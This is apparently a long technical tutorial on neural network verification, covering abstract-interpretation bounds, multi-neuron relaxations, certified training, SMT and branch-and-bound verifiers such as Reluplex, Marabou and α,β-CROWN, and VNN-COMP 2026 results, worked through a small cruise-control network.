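The way a verifier checks the output can matter as much as the abstract domain. Singh and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and two class scores, o0 and o1. The property to prove is that o0 stays larger than o1 when each input moves by up to 0.3 from (0.3, 0.4). With intervals, o0 ranges from 0.6 to 2.3 and o1 from -1.3 to 1.6. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. Zonotopes and DeepPoly instead bound the difference o0 - o1, with lower bounds of 0.11 and 0.2 respectively. Both bounds are positive, so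 either one proves the property.

This comparison is a little unfair to intervals. The last layer computes o0 = h1 + h2 + 0.5 and o1 = 2h1 - h2 - 1, where h1 lies in [0.1, 1.3] and h2 in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting first gives

o0 - o1 = -h1 + 2h2 + 1.5 ≥ -1.3 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.2.

Intervals therefore also prove the property if the subtraction is part of the last layer. PyRAT adds such a layer automatically, but an engineer who compares two separate output ranges by hand can miss an easy proof.

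### From AI2 to current tools

AI2, which Gehr and colleagues published in 2018, was an early analyser of this kind. It used boxes, zonotopes and general polyhedra to check whether image classifiers keep their decision when pixel intensities change. For an unstable neuron, it cut the shape at zero, applied the exact rule to each part and joined the parts into one shape. It processed neurons one at a time, so their order could affect the result and the work was hard to parallelise. The sloped band and the linear bounds avoid both problems because they treat all neurons in a layer independently. CROWN appeared in 2018. DeepPoly followed in 2019 and also covered geometric changes to an image, such as rotation. Methods in this family have since handled networks with up to a million neurons or more than 100 layers, according to Singh and colleagues, although such results depend heavily on the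 property being verified and how the network was trained.

Current tools combine domains. By default, PyRAT runs intervals alongside its other domains and intersects the results. For the small network, the interval result [0, 4] and the zonotope result [-1, 3] together give [0, 3]. PyRAT can also add the constraints h ≥ z and h ≥ 0 for the output h of each unstable neuron, which reduces the band to a triangle. It then optimises the bound by adjusting a multiplier on each constraint. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, so the search can stop early. Linear-bound tools can similarly tighten their results by tuning the slope α of each lower bound αz, which is sound for every α from 0 to 1.

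Lemesle and colleagues report industrial uses of PyRAT on networks that detect mooring line failures, on image classifiers with inputs of up to 224 by 224 colour pixels, and, with Airbus, on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. PyRAT can account for rounding in its own calculations only when it runs on a CPU.

Recent work also gets more out of linear bounds that a verifier has already computed. The method in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses them to cut away parts of the input region that cannot contain a violation. It then tightens the bounds over the remaining part, all on graphics processors and without an external solver. The small network shows why this helps. Since y ≤ x1 + 2, a demand above 2.5 is possible only where x1 is greater than 0.5. If x1 lies between 0.5 and 1, both z1 and z2 lie in [-0.5, 2], and the upper line for each ReLU becomes 0.8z + 0.4. Back-substitution then gives

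y ≤ 0.8(z1 + z2) + 0.8 = 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This is below 2.5, so the requirement holds over the whole box. The second pass uses the same kind of bounds as the first, but it succeeds because the lines fit better over a smaller region.

### Bounding several neurons together

No method that treats the two neurons separately can prove a bound below 3 in a single pass over the full box. The tightest convex shape around ReLU on [-2, 2] is the triangle bounded by the lines 0, z and 0.5z + 1. With a separate triangle for each neuron, both sums can still be 1 while both ReLUs are 1.5. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier.

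In 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, proposed bounding small groups of neurons together. Their worked example contains the same two sums over the same box. Separate ranges allow every pair (z1, z2) in a square, but the pairs that really occur fill only a diamond inside it, where |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. Because ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, it follows that

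2·ReLU(z1) + 2·ReLU(z2) = z1 + z2 + |z1| + |z2| ≤ z1 + z2 + 2.

The left side is 2y, and z1 + z2 is 2x1, so y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2. The bound of 2 is the exact maximum of y and proves the requirement in one pass.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues measured the gain on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with nine layers of 200 neurons, where each pixel could change by up to 0.015. The volume of the box around the outputs was about 4.5 × 10^14 when neurons were analysed singly, 5.1 × 10^7 in pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 in groups of three. The volume is the product of ten widths, one for each digit, so the typical width fell by a much smaller factor, from about 29 to 6 and then to 3.5. This is still a large improvement.

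The drawback is cost, since the number of joint constraints grows exponentially with the size of the group. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, count 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. They therefore select only two or three neurons in one layer, chosen by a score that estimates where separate bounds do most harm. They added this to Marabou, a verifier built around an SMT solver, as a replacement for its initial DeepPoly pass. On 344 robustness queries for digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes each, the results were:

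| Initial bounds | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 |
| Joint bounds for a few chosen neurons | 301 |
| Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 |

Computing joint bounds for nearly all neurons did worst because it used up the available time. Much of the gain from the selective version came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On a similar network with five layers, DeepPoly alone already solved 97. This is consistent with errors building up from layer to layer, though two networks are weak evidence for a general rule. Plain DeepPoly was faster on many easy queries, so joint bounds are worth trying mainly after a faster method has failed.

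Larger groups do not remove the problem completely. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that even the best possible convex bounds on a whole layer can differ from the exact answer by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, the first layer can output the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1). Any convex shape that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1), because it lies halfway between them. The later layers take the first layer's output (u1, u2) and compute |u1 - 1| + |u2 - 1|, which is at least 1 for every point the first layer can output but 0 at (1, 1). The bound therefore includes 0, which the network cannot output. Bounding a fixed number of consecutive layers together does not solve the problem in general either.

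Joint bounds have a theoretical advantage. Mao and colleagues showed that engineers can rewrite any ReLU network, without changing the function it computes, so that joint bounds on each layer become exact. Single-neuron bounds cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers, however it is rewritten. But the rewriting adds neurons, so the verifier would check a different network from the one in the car, and someone would have to show that the two are equivalent.

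### Training a network that is easier to prove

An engineer who controls the training can also train the network so that quickly computed bounds are enough to verify it. In certified training, the program bounds the class scores for each training image over all permitted pixel changes. It then adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores highest even in the worst combination of those bounds.

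Two changes to the small network show how this can make the controller worse. Multiplying the four weights in its first layer by 0.625 reduces the interval bound on y from 4 to 2.5, which proves the requirement. But it also lowers the true maximum from 2 to 1.25 m/s², so the car is slower to close a large gap. The second change replaces the network with y = 2·ReLU(x1). Its interval bound of 2 equals its true maximum, but it does not use the speed of the vehicle ahead. In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues describe a similar effect in image classifiers, where proofs for networks with certified training do not rely on spurious image features but also leave out some meaningful ones.

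Surprisingly, intervals work better in training than tighter bounds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations from earlier research. Tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth and harder to optimise, and training with intervals produces networks on which interval bounds are themselves tight. Too much weight on the intervals hurts accuracy, so current methods mix them with adversarial training, which uses the most harmful pixel changes that an attack program can find. The objective has the form

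(1 - α) × (loss under attack) + α × (loss from interval bounds).

In the version by Melis and colleagues, the part for attacks trains the network to imitate a second network of the same design that has had only adversarial training. The table compares the two. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. "Proved" means the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, with a proof that no permitted change alters the classification.

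| Images | Largest pixel change | Accuracy, adversarial training only | Accuracy, with interval bounds | Proved, with interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs, 200 classes) | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

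For the networks with adversarial training only, Melis and colleagues put the proved share at about zero, because the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images in each set within 1,000 seconds. Those networks were not necessarily fragile, since a strong attack program failed against 72.41% of the CIFAR-10 images with changes of 2/255. Adding interval bounds to the training lowered that share slightly, to 68.39%, and reduced ordinary accuracy by more than nine percentage points, but the verifier could now prove 65.08%.

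For changes of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the loss was almost 20 points. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned four methods and compared them across the full range of trade-offs between accuracy and provability. They found that newer methods improved only marginally on the original interval method at 8/255, but were clearly better for smaller changes. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse, so the figures in the table may be somewhat optimistic too.

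A classifier that misclassifies one in five undisturbed photographs is a poor candidate for detecting pedestrians, no matter how many of its answers come with a proof. The loss of accuracy may be smaller for a controller with a few physical inputs and a simple output limit, but these experiments covered only image classifiers.

### How to read "not proved"

PyRAT can return four verdicts. "True" means that it proved the property, and "False" comes with a counterexample. "Unknown" means that it could do neither with the chosen domains and options, and "Timeout" means that it ran out of time. The upper bound of 3 for the small network would lead to "Unknown" for the limit of 2.5. This is not evidence of a violation, because the values between 2.5 and 3 may all be extra points added by the approximation, as they are in this example.

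The altered network from the first worked example shows why the bound alone cannot settle the matter. It has a third neuron, z3 = x1 + x2 - 1, and it really does break the requirement. Since z3 lies between -3 and 1, the upper line for its ReLU is 0.25(z3 + 3), and back-substitution gives

y ≤ 1.25x1 + 0.25x2 + 2.5 ≤ 4.

The analysis therefore returns "not proved" for both networks, although only one is safe. The larger bound does not indicate that a network is unsafe, because intervals also gave 4 for the safe network.

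A sensible next step is to run the network at the input where the bound is highest. For the original network, the bound is highest wherever x1 = 1, and the output there is 2, which is within the limit. For the altered network, it is highest at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the counterexample already found. PyRAT also tries random inputs and attacks before it starts the analysis. A search that finds no counterexample is still only a set of tests, so the record should list the property as open rather than passed. The engineer can then try joint bounds or a more precise domain, or let the verifier split the problem into cases.

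## Deciding the property exactly with SMT solvers and branch and bound

For the small cruise control, one pass of linear bounds gave y ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove the required limit of 2.5, even though the true maximum is 2. A complete verifier can settle the question by splitting the problem into cases in which the network is simpler. In a ReLU network, it splits on the sign of each unstable neuron's input. For example, ReLU(z1) is 0 when z1 ≤ 0 and z1 when z1 ≥ 0. Once every unstable neuron has been assigned to one side, the network is a linear function, and linear arithmetic gives an exact answer for that case.

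### How an SMT solver searches

An SMT solver combines a satisfiability (SAT) engine, which handles the yes-or-no choices, with a theory solver, which handles the arithmetic. This design is called DPLL(T), after the 1961 search procedure of Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The T stands for the theory, which for ReLU networks is linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

The SAT engine sets an open choice to yes or no, then fills in whatever follows from its stored rules. For example, if a stored rule is "A or B" and A is no, then B must be yes. The theory solver checks whether the constraints for the current choices can all hold at once. If they cannot, the engine stores a rule that excludes this combination, goes back and tries another. The answer is "satisfiable" if the engine has made every choice and the constraints can still all hold, and "unsatisfiable" if no combination is left.

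For linear constraints, the theory solver usually runs the simplex method. This method gives every variable a value so that all equations hold, although some values may lie outside their limits. It moves one such value back to its limit and adjusts another variable to keep the equations true. If no variable has room for that adjustment, the constraints contradict each other.

General-purpose SMT solvers read a language called SMT-LIB, in which the cruise control and the negated requirement take a few lines:

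```
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(define-fun z1 () Real (+ x1 x2))
(define-fun z2 () Real (- x1 x2))
(define-fun y () Real (+ (ite (>= z1 0.0) z1 0.0)
                         (ite (>= z2 0.0) z2 0.0)))
(assert (<= (- 1.0) x1 1.0))
(assert (<= (- 1.0) x2 1.0))
(assert (> y 2.5))
(check-sat)
```

Each "ite" (if-then-else) expresses a ReLU as a choice between two linear cases. As in VNN-LIB, the file describes a violation of the requirement, so "unsatisfiable" means that the requirement holds.

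### Three cases that settle the limit

Suppose the search starts with z1. If z1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU contributes nothing, and the upper line from the previous section bounds the other one:

y = ReLU(z2) ≤ 0.5z2 + 1 ≤ 2.

No demand above 2.5 is possible here, so this case is closed. If z1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals z1, and the same line for z2 gives

y ≤ z1 + 0.5z2 + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

This case stays open, so it has to be split on z2:

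- If z2 ≤ 0, then y = z1 ≤ 2.
- If z2 ≥ 0, then y = z1 + z2 = 2x1 ≤ 2.

These three closed cases cover the whole box, so y ≤ 2.5 holds for every input. A general-purpose solver may need four cases, because it does not have the sloped line and must also decide z2 in the first case.

If the limit is 1.5 instead, a violation where both sums are at least 0 needs 2x1 > 1.5, with x2 between -x1 and x1. The point x1 = 1, x2 = 0 satisfies this, and the network's output there is 1 + 1 = 2. The solver reports "satisfiable" and returns the point as a counterexample. It could also return (0.8, 0.3), where y is 1.6, because it stops at the first violation it finds, which may not be the worst.

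An engineer can find the worst case by repeating the query with different limits. The three cases above also prove y ≤ 2, and any lower limit fails at (1, 0), so the requirement has a margin of exactly 0.5 m/s². Linear bounds could not distinguish the original network from the altered one with the third neuron, z3 = x1 + x2 - 1, but the search proves the requirement for the original and finds a counterexample for the altered network.

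### Why the number of cases can explode

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so n of them give up to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for n = 300. A good search avoids most of these cases in practice, but there is a theoretical reason to expect that no method can do so for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a violation is quick to check once found, and that a method which found violations quickly for every network would also solve many other famously hard problems quickly.

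The proof turns one of those problems, called 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. In the network, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true, and "not c" becomes 1 - c. The clause becomes

1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - (1 - c)),

which is 1 if at least one of its three parts is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the clauses. With n clauses, it reaches n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier asked to prove that the output stays below n therefore has to solve the puzzle.

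This only works if every input is exactly 0 or 1. One way to ensure this is to require x - ReLU(2x - 1) = 0 for each input, which is true only when x = 0 or x = 1. The formula that Katz and colleagues published for this purpose also allows 0.5. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) fixes this step and a gap elsewhere in the proof, so the result stands. It also shows that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

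Their version of the proof shows that the difficulty lies in determining which neurons are active, meaning that they have positive sums. Once these are known, only a linear problem remains, which computers solve quickly. If the number of ReLUs is capped, solving time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network. For engineers, the number of unstable neurons therefore matters more than the total number. A smaller input region, tighter bounds and certified training all reduce the number of unstable neurons.

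Proving a property can take longer than finding a violation, because a proof may have to cover a huge number of cases, while a counterexample is a single input that anyone can check by running the network once. A project that expects its network to be safe should therefore allow more time for verification than one that expects to find faults.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, general-purpose solvers could handle only very small networks. Goubault and Putot write in *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks* that the if-then-else encoding fails beyond a few dozen neurons. Reluplex, which extends the simplex algorithm, delays splitting each ReLU into cases. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for the sum z and one for the output h, and at first allows them to disagree. Simplex already lets variables violate their bounds and then corrects them. Reluplex also corrects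 pairs in which h is not ReLU(z), by changing either h or z.

Here is one possible run on the cruise control with the limit of 1.5. All variables start at 0.

1. The demand y is too low for a violation, so the solver raises it to 1.6, which makes h1 = 1.6.
2. Now h1 disagrees with z1, which is still 0. The solver sets z1 to 1.6.
3. Since z1 = x1 + x2 and neither input can exceed 1, it sets x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.6. This makes z2 = 0.4.
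4. The output h2 is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.4, and y becomes 2.

All the constraints now hold, so (1, 0.6) is a counterexample. The run needed no splits, but with other choices of which variable absorbs a change, repairing one ReLU can repeatedly break the other. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it once the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. It also keeps tightening the limits on each variable. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened limits had fixed all the others as active or inactive.

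The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design used a table of more than 2 GB to map the positions and speeds of two aircraft to advice such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right". An experimental version replaced the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The networks score each piece of advice, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

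Katz and colleagues first compared solvers on eight simple queries, all of which had a solution, with a limit of four hours each. The SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. They then checked ten safety properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
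|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
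| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

The times come from a 2017 prototype and don't indicate how fast current tools are, but the study showed that complete verification could handle networks intended for real use. It also shows two ways to deal with a counterexample. The violation in the last row matched a fault already seen in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row were later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. A decision like that may be right, but an ISO 26262 project would have to change the requirement and justify the change with reasons that don't depend on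 the proof having failed.

Katz and colleagues also measured how the running time depends on the size of the region. For one input point, they checked whether the advice stays the same when each input changes by up to δ. The proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for 0.1, so a region ten times as wide took more than 2,000 times as long.

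Rounding error could make a result marked "proved" in the table wrong. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated rounding error at regular intervals, which Katz and colleagues said increased their confidence but did not guarantee soundness.

### Marabou and learning from failed cases

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that still splits on ReLUs but now tries to reduce the sum of their violations to zero, instead of repairing them one at a time. If it succeeds, it has found a counterexample.

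For the cruise control with the original limit of 2.5, the total disagreement cannot reach zero. A violation needs h1 + h2 > 2.5, but the correct outputs never add up to more than 2, so the total always exceeds 0.5. Marabou then splits, preferably on the ReLU it estimates has the most influence on the total. For each new case, it also runs the DeepPoly analysis described earlier with the latest limits on each variable, and uses the tighter bounds in the search.

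A case that fails can also rule out other cases. In the altered network, z3 = z1 - 1, so no input makes z1 negative and z3 positive. If the network had 50 more neurons and the solver reached this contradiction after deciding 20 of them, a simple search would back up one step and could meet the same contradiction under thousands of other combinations. A solver with clause learning stores the rule "z1 is active or z3 is inactive". Whenever it later sets z1 to inactive, it sets z3 to inactive too, whatever it has decided about the other neurons.

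NeuralSAT, described in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023), bases its whole search on such rules. It has one yes-or-no variable per neuron, and its theory solver combines linear programming with abstract bounds. It sometimes restarts the search, for example after 300 cases, and splits on the neurons in a different order. It keeps the stored rules after a restart because they are facts about the network. On one hard set of problems, learning and restarts together raised the number of properties that NeuralSAT settled by 53%.

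A rule is more useful when it mentions fewer neurons. A rule that lists every decision made so far excludes only the case that has just failed. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects Marabou to a modern SAT solver and uses the arithmetic to derive shorter rules. When a case fails, Marabou can record which constraints contradict each other. PICID traces these constraints back to the decisions behind them and leaves the other decisions out of the rule. The same records can serve as a certificate that a separate program checks.

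### Abstract bounds inside the search

SMT solvers and abstract interpretation started as rival approaches, but they are closely related. A third way of writing the problem, as a mixed-integer program, makes this easy to see. For a sum z between -2 and 2, it describes the output h of a ReLU with a switch δ:

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z + 2(1 - δ), h ≤ 2δ.

The neuron is active with h = z when δ = 1, and inactive with h = 0 when δ = 0. If δ may take any value from 0 to 1, adding the last two conditions gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ 0.5z + 1, which is the upper line from the linear bounds. The exact problem therefore differs from the approximation only in requiring δ to be either 0 or 1. Splitting on a neuron fixes its δ at one of these values, which removes the approximation for that neuron.

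Branch and bound uses this connection. The verifier keeps a list of open cases and computes bounds for one at a time. If the bounds rule out a violation, it closes the case. Otherwise, it splits the case in two. The cruise control proof with three cases worked this way. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the combination as the basis of most modern verifiers.

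Early branch-and-bound tools ran a linear programming solver on every case. Bound propagation is much faster, especially on graphics processors, but it used to ignore some of the information in a split. Suppose the cruise control had another neuron with the sum x1 - 0.5. In the case where z1 and z2 are both at most 0, adding the two conditions gives 2x1 ≤ 0, so x1 cannot be positive and the extra neuron is always off. Ordinary bound propagation uses only the box, where x1 goes up to 1, and so treats the neuron as unstable.

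Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a cheap way to include these conditions. Since z1 and z2 are not positive in this case, subtracting multiples of them can only make an expression larger or leave it unchanged:

x1 - 0.5 ≤ x1 - 0.5 - β1·z1 - β2·z2, for any β1, β2 ≥ 0.

With both multipliers at 0, the right side can be as large as 0.5. With both at 0.5, x1 and x2 cancel and the bound is -0.5, so the neuron is off. The verifier searches for good multipliers with a few steps of gradient ascent, the kind of calculation used to train networks. As with PyRAT's multipliers, the search can stop at any point. The method also detects cases that contain no inputs, such as z1 ≤ 0 together with z3 ≥ 0 in the altered network, because the multipliers can then make the bound on y arbitrarily low.

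Wang and colleagues report that this made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than versions based on linear programming. Their tool, α,β-CROWN, is named after the two sets of numbers it tunes, α for the slopes of the lower lines and β for the split conditions. It first attacks the network to find a counterexample, then tries a proof without splitting, and only then starts branch and bound. For smaller networks it can also use the mixed-integer form, according to the team's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

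### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons. For the cruise control, halving the range of x1 closes the lower half immediately, with a bound of about 1.33. The upper half has a bound of 2.67 and must be split again, into quarters with bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so this method also ends with three closed cases.

Input splitting suits controllers with a few physical inputs. Marabou splits the inputs by default when it divides a problem with ten or fewer inputs among several processors, and PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. On an image with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel changes very little. Input splitting also makes an unfinished run easier to use, because each closed case is a box in physical units. The engineer could report, for instance, that the limit holds for every gap error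 below some value, while the rest remains undecided.

However, input splitting may never finish when the limit equals the true maximum. For example, the requirement y ≤ 2 causes this problem in the small box where x1 and x2 both lie between 0.9 and 1. The sum z2 can still have either sign there, and the linear bound is 2.05. Halving the box in both directions lowers the bound to 2.025, but repeated halving never brings it to 2. Splitting on the two neurons instead proves y ≤ 2 in three cases. A limit with some margin above the true maximum also avoids the problem.

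### Choosing where to split

A run can take a minute or a day depending on the order of the splits. If the verifier starts by halving x2 instead of x1, both halves of the cruise control's box give a bound of 2.67, which leaves two open cases instead of one. A large network may have thousands of candidate splits, and a poor early choice affects every branch below it.

Most tools rank the neurons with a quick estimate. The standard method in α,β-CROWN also tries one split on each of the best candidates before choosing. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it is worth looking two splits ahead. Its method picks 10 or 15 promising neurons. For each one, it tries both sides, adds a second split on each side, recomputes the bounds and scores the results. It then restores the original state and makes the split with the best score.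 Because this takes a lot of computation, the verifier does it only for the first few levels of the search and then returns to its usual method.

In Marabou, the score depends on how many other neurons stop being unstable. If a split settles a neurons on one side and b on the other, the score is

ab / (a + b + 1).

A split that settles nine neurons on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8, while one that settles five on each side scores about 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because the verifier has to close both sides, and a side where little has changed is nearly as hard as the original problem.

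The trial splits can also tighten bounds, because a bound that holds in every trial case holds in general. Suppose a later neuron in the cruise control had the sum y - 2.2. The first pass of linear bounds allows y up to 3, so this neuron looks unstable. After trial splits on z1 and z2, y is at most 2 in every case, so the neuron is always off. Marabou can keep this fact even if it then splits elsewhere.

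Davis and colleagues tested Marabou with a limit of 30 minutes per query. Each row compares one of its existing ways of choosing splits with the same method plus lookahead:

| Queries | Existing method | Solved without lookahead | Solved with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions defined by neuron activity (235) | BaBSR | 30 | 47 |
| Same | Pseudo-impact | 19 | 24 |
| Networks from computer systems (120) | BaBSR | 80 | 80 |
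| Same | Pseudo-impact | 82 | 94 |
| Digit classifier, 4 layers of 256 neurons (500) | BaBSR | 281 | 286 |
| Same | Pseudo-impact | 298 | 295 |

Davis and colleagues highlight the 57% improvement from 30 to 47 solved queries, but it seems sensitive to their depth setting. Marabou solved 47 of these queries with the depth set to 5, but only 36 with it set to either 4 or 6. Lookahead also slows down easy problems. It increased the time for one query from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, though it cut the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

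In α,β-CROWN the effect was smaller and steadier. On image classifiers, the number of solved queries rose only from 617 to 619 out of 1,072, but the proofs that needed branch and bound took roughly 15 to 25% less time. Among other recent approaches, the clipping method in *Clip-and-Verify*, described earlier, reduced the number of cases by up to 96%, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports average time savings of 17 to 30% on image classifiers. More than 40% of the queries in the α,β-CROWN experiment still reached their time limits of a few minutes without an answer. A verifier that is complete in theory can therefore time out in practice, and a timeout supports the safety case no better than an "unknown" result.

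## Choosing a verifier and judging what it can handle

Almost any verifier can handle the small cruise control network because it has only two unstable neurons. For a larger network, an engineer has to choose a tool and predict whether it will finish. The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, which began in 2020 and held its seventh edition in Lisbon in July 2026.

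### The 2026 competition

The results appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each team submits a tool with its own settings, and the organisers run it on rented machines of equal cost. A query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related queries. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout earns nothing. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Finishing faster within the time limit does not raise the score.

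The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, so a perfect score was 2,400. Thirteen tools took part. The table shows the top four and SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline.

| Tool | Score | Queries solved | Proved | Refuted | Licences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | Gurobi, for some queries |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | Gurobi |
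| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | CEA licence (closed source, free for academic research) |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | Gurobi |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | none |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues counted 16 benchmarks in the main track. It scored 1566.9 out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1430.2 and PyRAT with 1228.4. The three tools solved 2,575, 2,437 and 2,092 queries. NeuralSAT's drop to fourth place in 2026 is largely due to penalties for wrong answers. Vibecheck is new, and its two developers built it in two months, with an AI coding assistant writing the code.

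The totals are a poor guide to a particular project. Nearly a third of the 2026 queries come from a single benchmark on classifying sentences. The proposers of several image benchmarks had also removed the queries that could be proved by quickly calculating bounds, so α,β-CROWN's 94% doesn't predict how often it will solve an engineer's own queries. Results on the benchmark most similar to the project are more useful. For a cruise control, that benchmark is a new set of 50 queries about one adaptive cruise control network, with about 100 seconds allowed for each. α,β-CROWN answered all 50, and Vibecheck and PyRAT answered 49 each, although the counts imply that the tools disagreed on at least one query. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of this benchmark, so its properties may be easier or harder to verify than a real project's.

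When several tools can handle a problem, other differences matter more than rank:

- PyRAT's team chose a machine with a graphics processor in 2026, so the score may not reflect what the tool achieves in its CPU mode, which a safety case would prefer because it accounts for rounding.
- Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, and an engineer who uses the default settings may get worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning.
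- Some "proved" answers are not proofs. SobolBox bases them on sampling, and its developer calls them unsound. NNV and n2v include a method with only probabilistic guarantees.
- Marabou took part in neither year, so the competition gives no current comparison for it.

### Why the parameter count misleads

The difficulty of a query depends on the region as well as the network. In the small cruise control, the point x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.2 gives z1 = 0.7 and z2 = 0.3. If each input varies by up to δ, z1 and z2 can each change by up to 2δ. If δ is at most 0.15, neither can become negative, so the network is linear over the region and one pass of bounds gives the exact answer. Above 0.15 the second neuron is unstable, and above 0.35 both are, so the number of sign combinations to consider rises from one to two to four.

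Extra parameters may add no difficulty at all. A thousand more neurons with the sum x1 - 5 would always be off and add no cases. Conversely, a network can become harder to verify without computing anything different. Where z1 stays positive, its ReLU can be replaced by

0.7 + ReLU(z1 - 0.7) - ReLU(0.7 - z1),

which equals z1 but turns one stable neuron into two unstable ones. A benchmark called Relusplitter contains networks that its proposers made harder by destabilising neurons in this way. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 of its queries in 2026, but PyRAT solved only 94.

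How a network was trained also affects how often a verifier times out. In one test that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness queries on networks with certified training, and about 5% of the queries timed out. For CIFAR-10 photographs with pixel changes of up to 2/255, 6.6% timed out on the standard network and 14.3% on a wider one. With changes of up to 8/255, 1.3% timed out on both, although the region was four times as wide in every direction. This is probably because the networks for 8/255 had been trained to keep their bounds tight over the larger region, which lowers accuracy, as described earlier.

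The next table compares five benchmarks. Each result is the best by any single tool, from 2025 for the first two rows and from 2026 for the rest.

| Network | Parameters | What varies | Time per query | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 physical inputs, often over wide ranges | 116 s | 186 of 186 (139 proved, 47 refuted) |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 numbers that control the image, over small ranges | about 17 min | 21 of 21 (9 proved, 12 refuted) |
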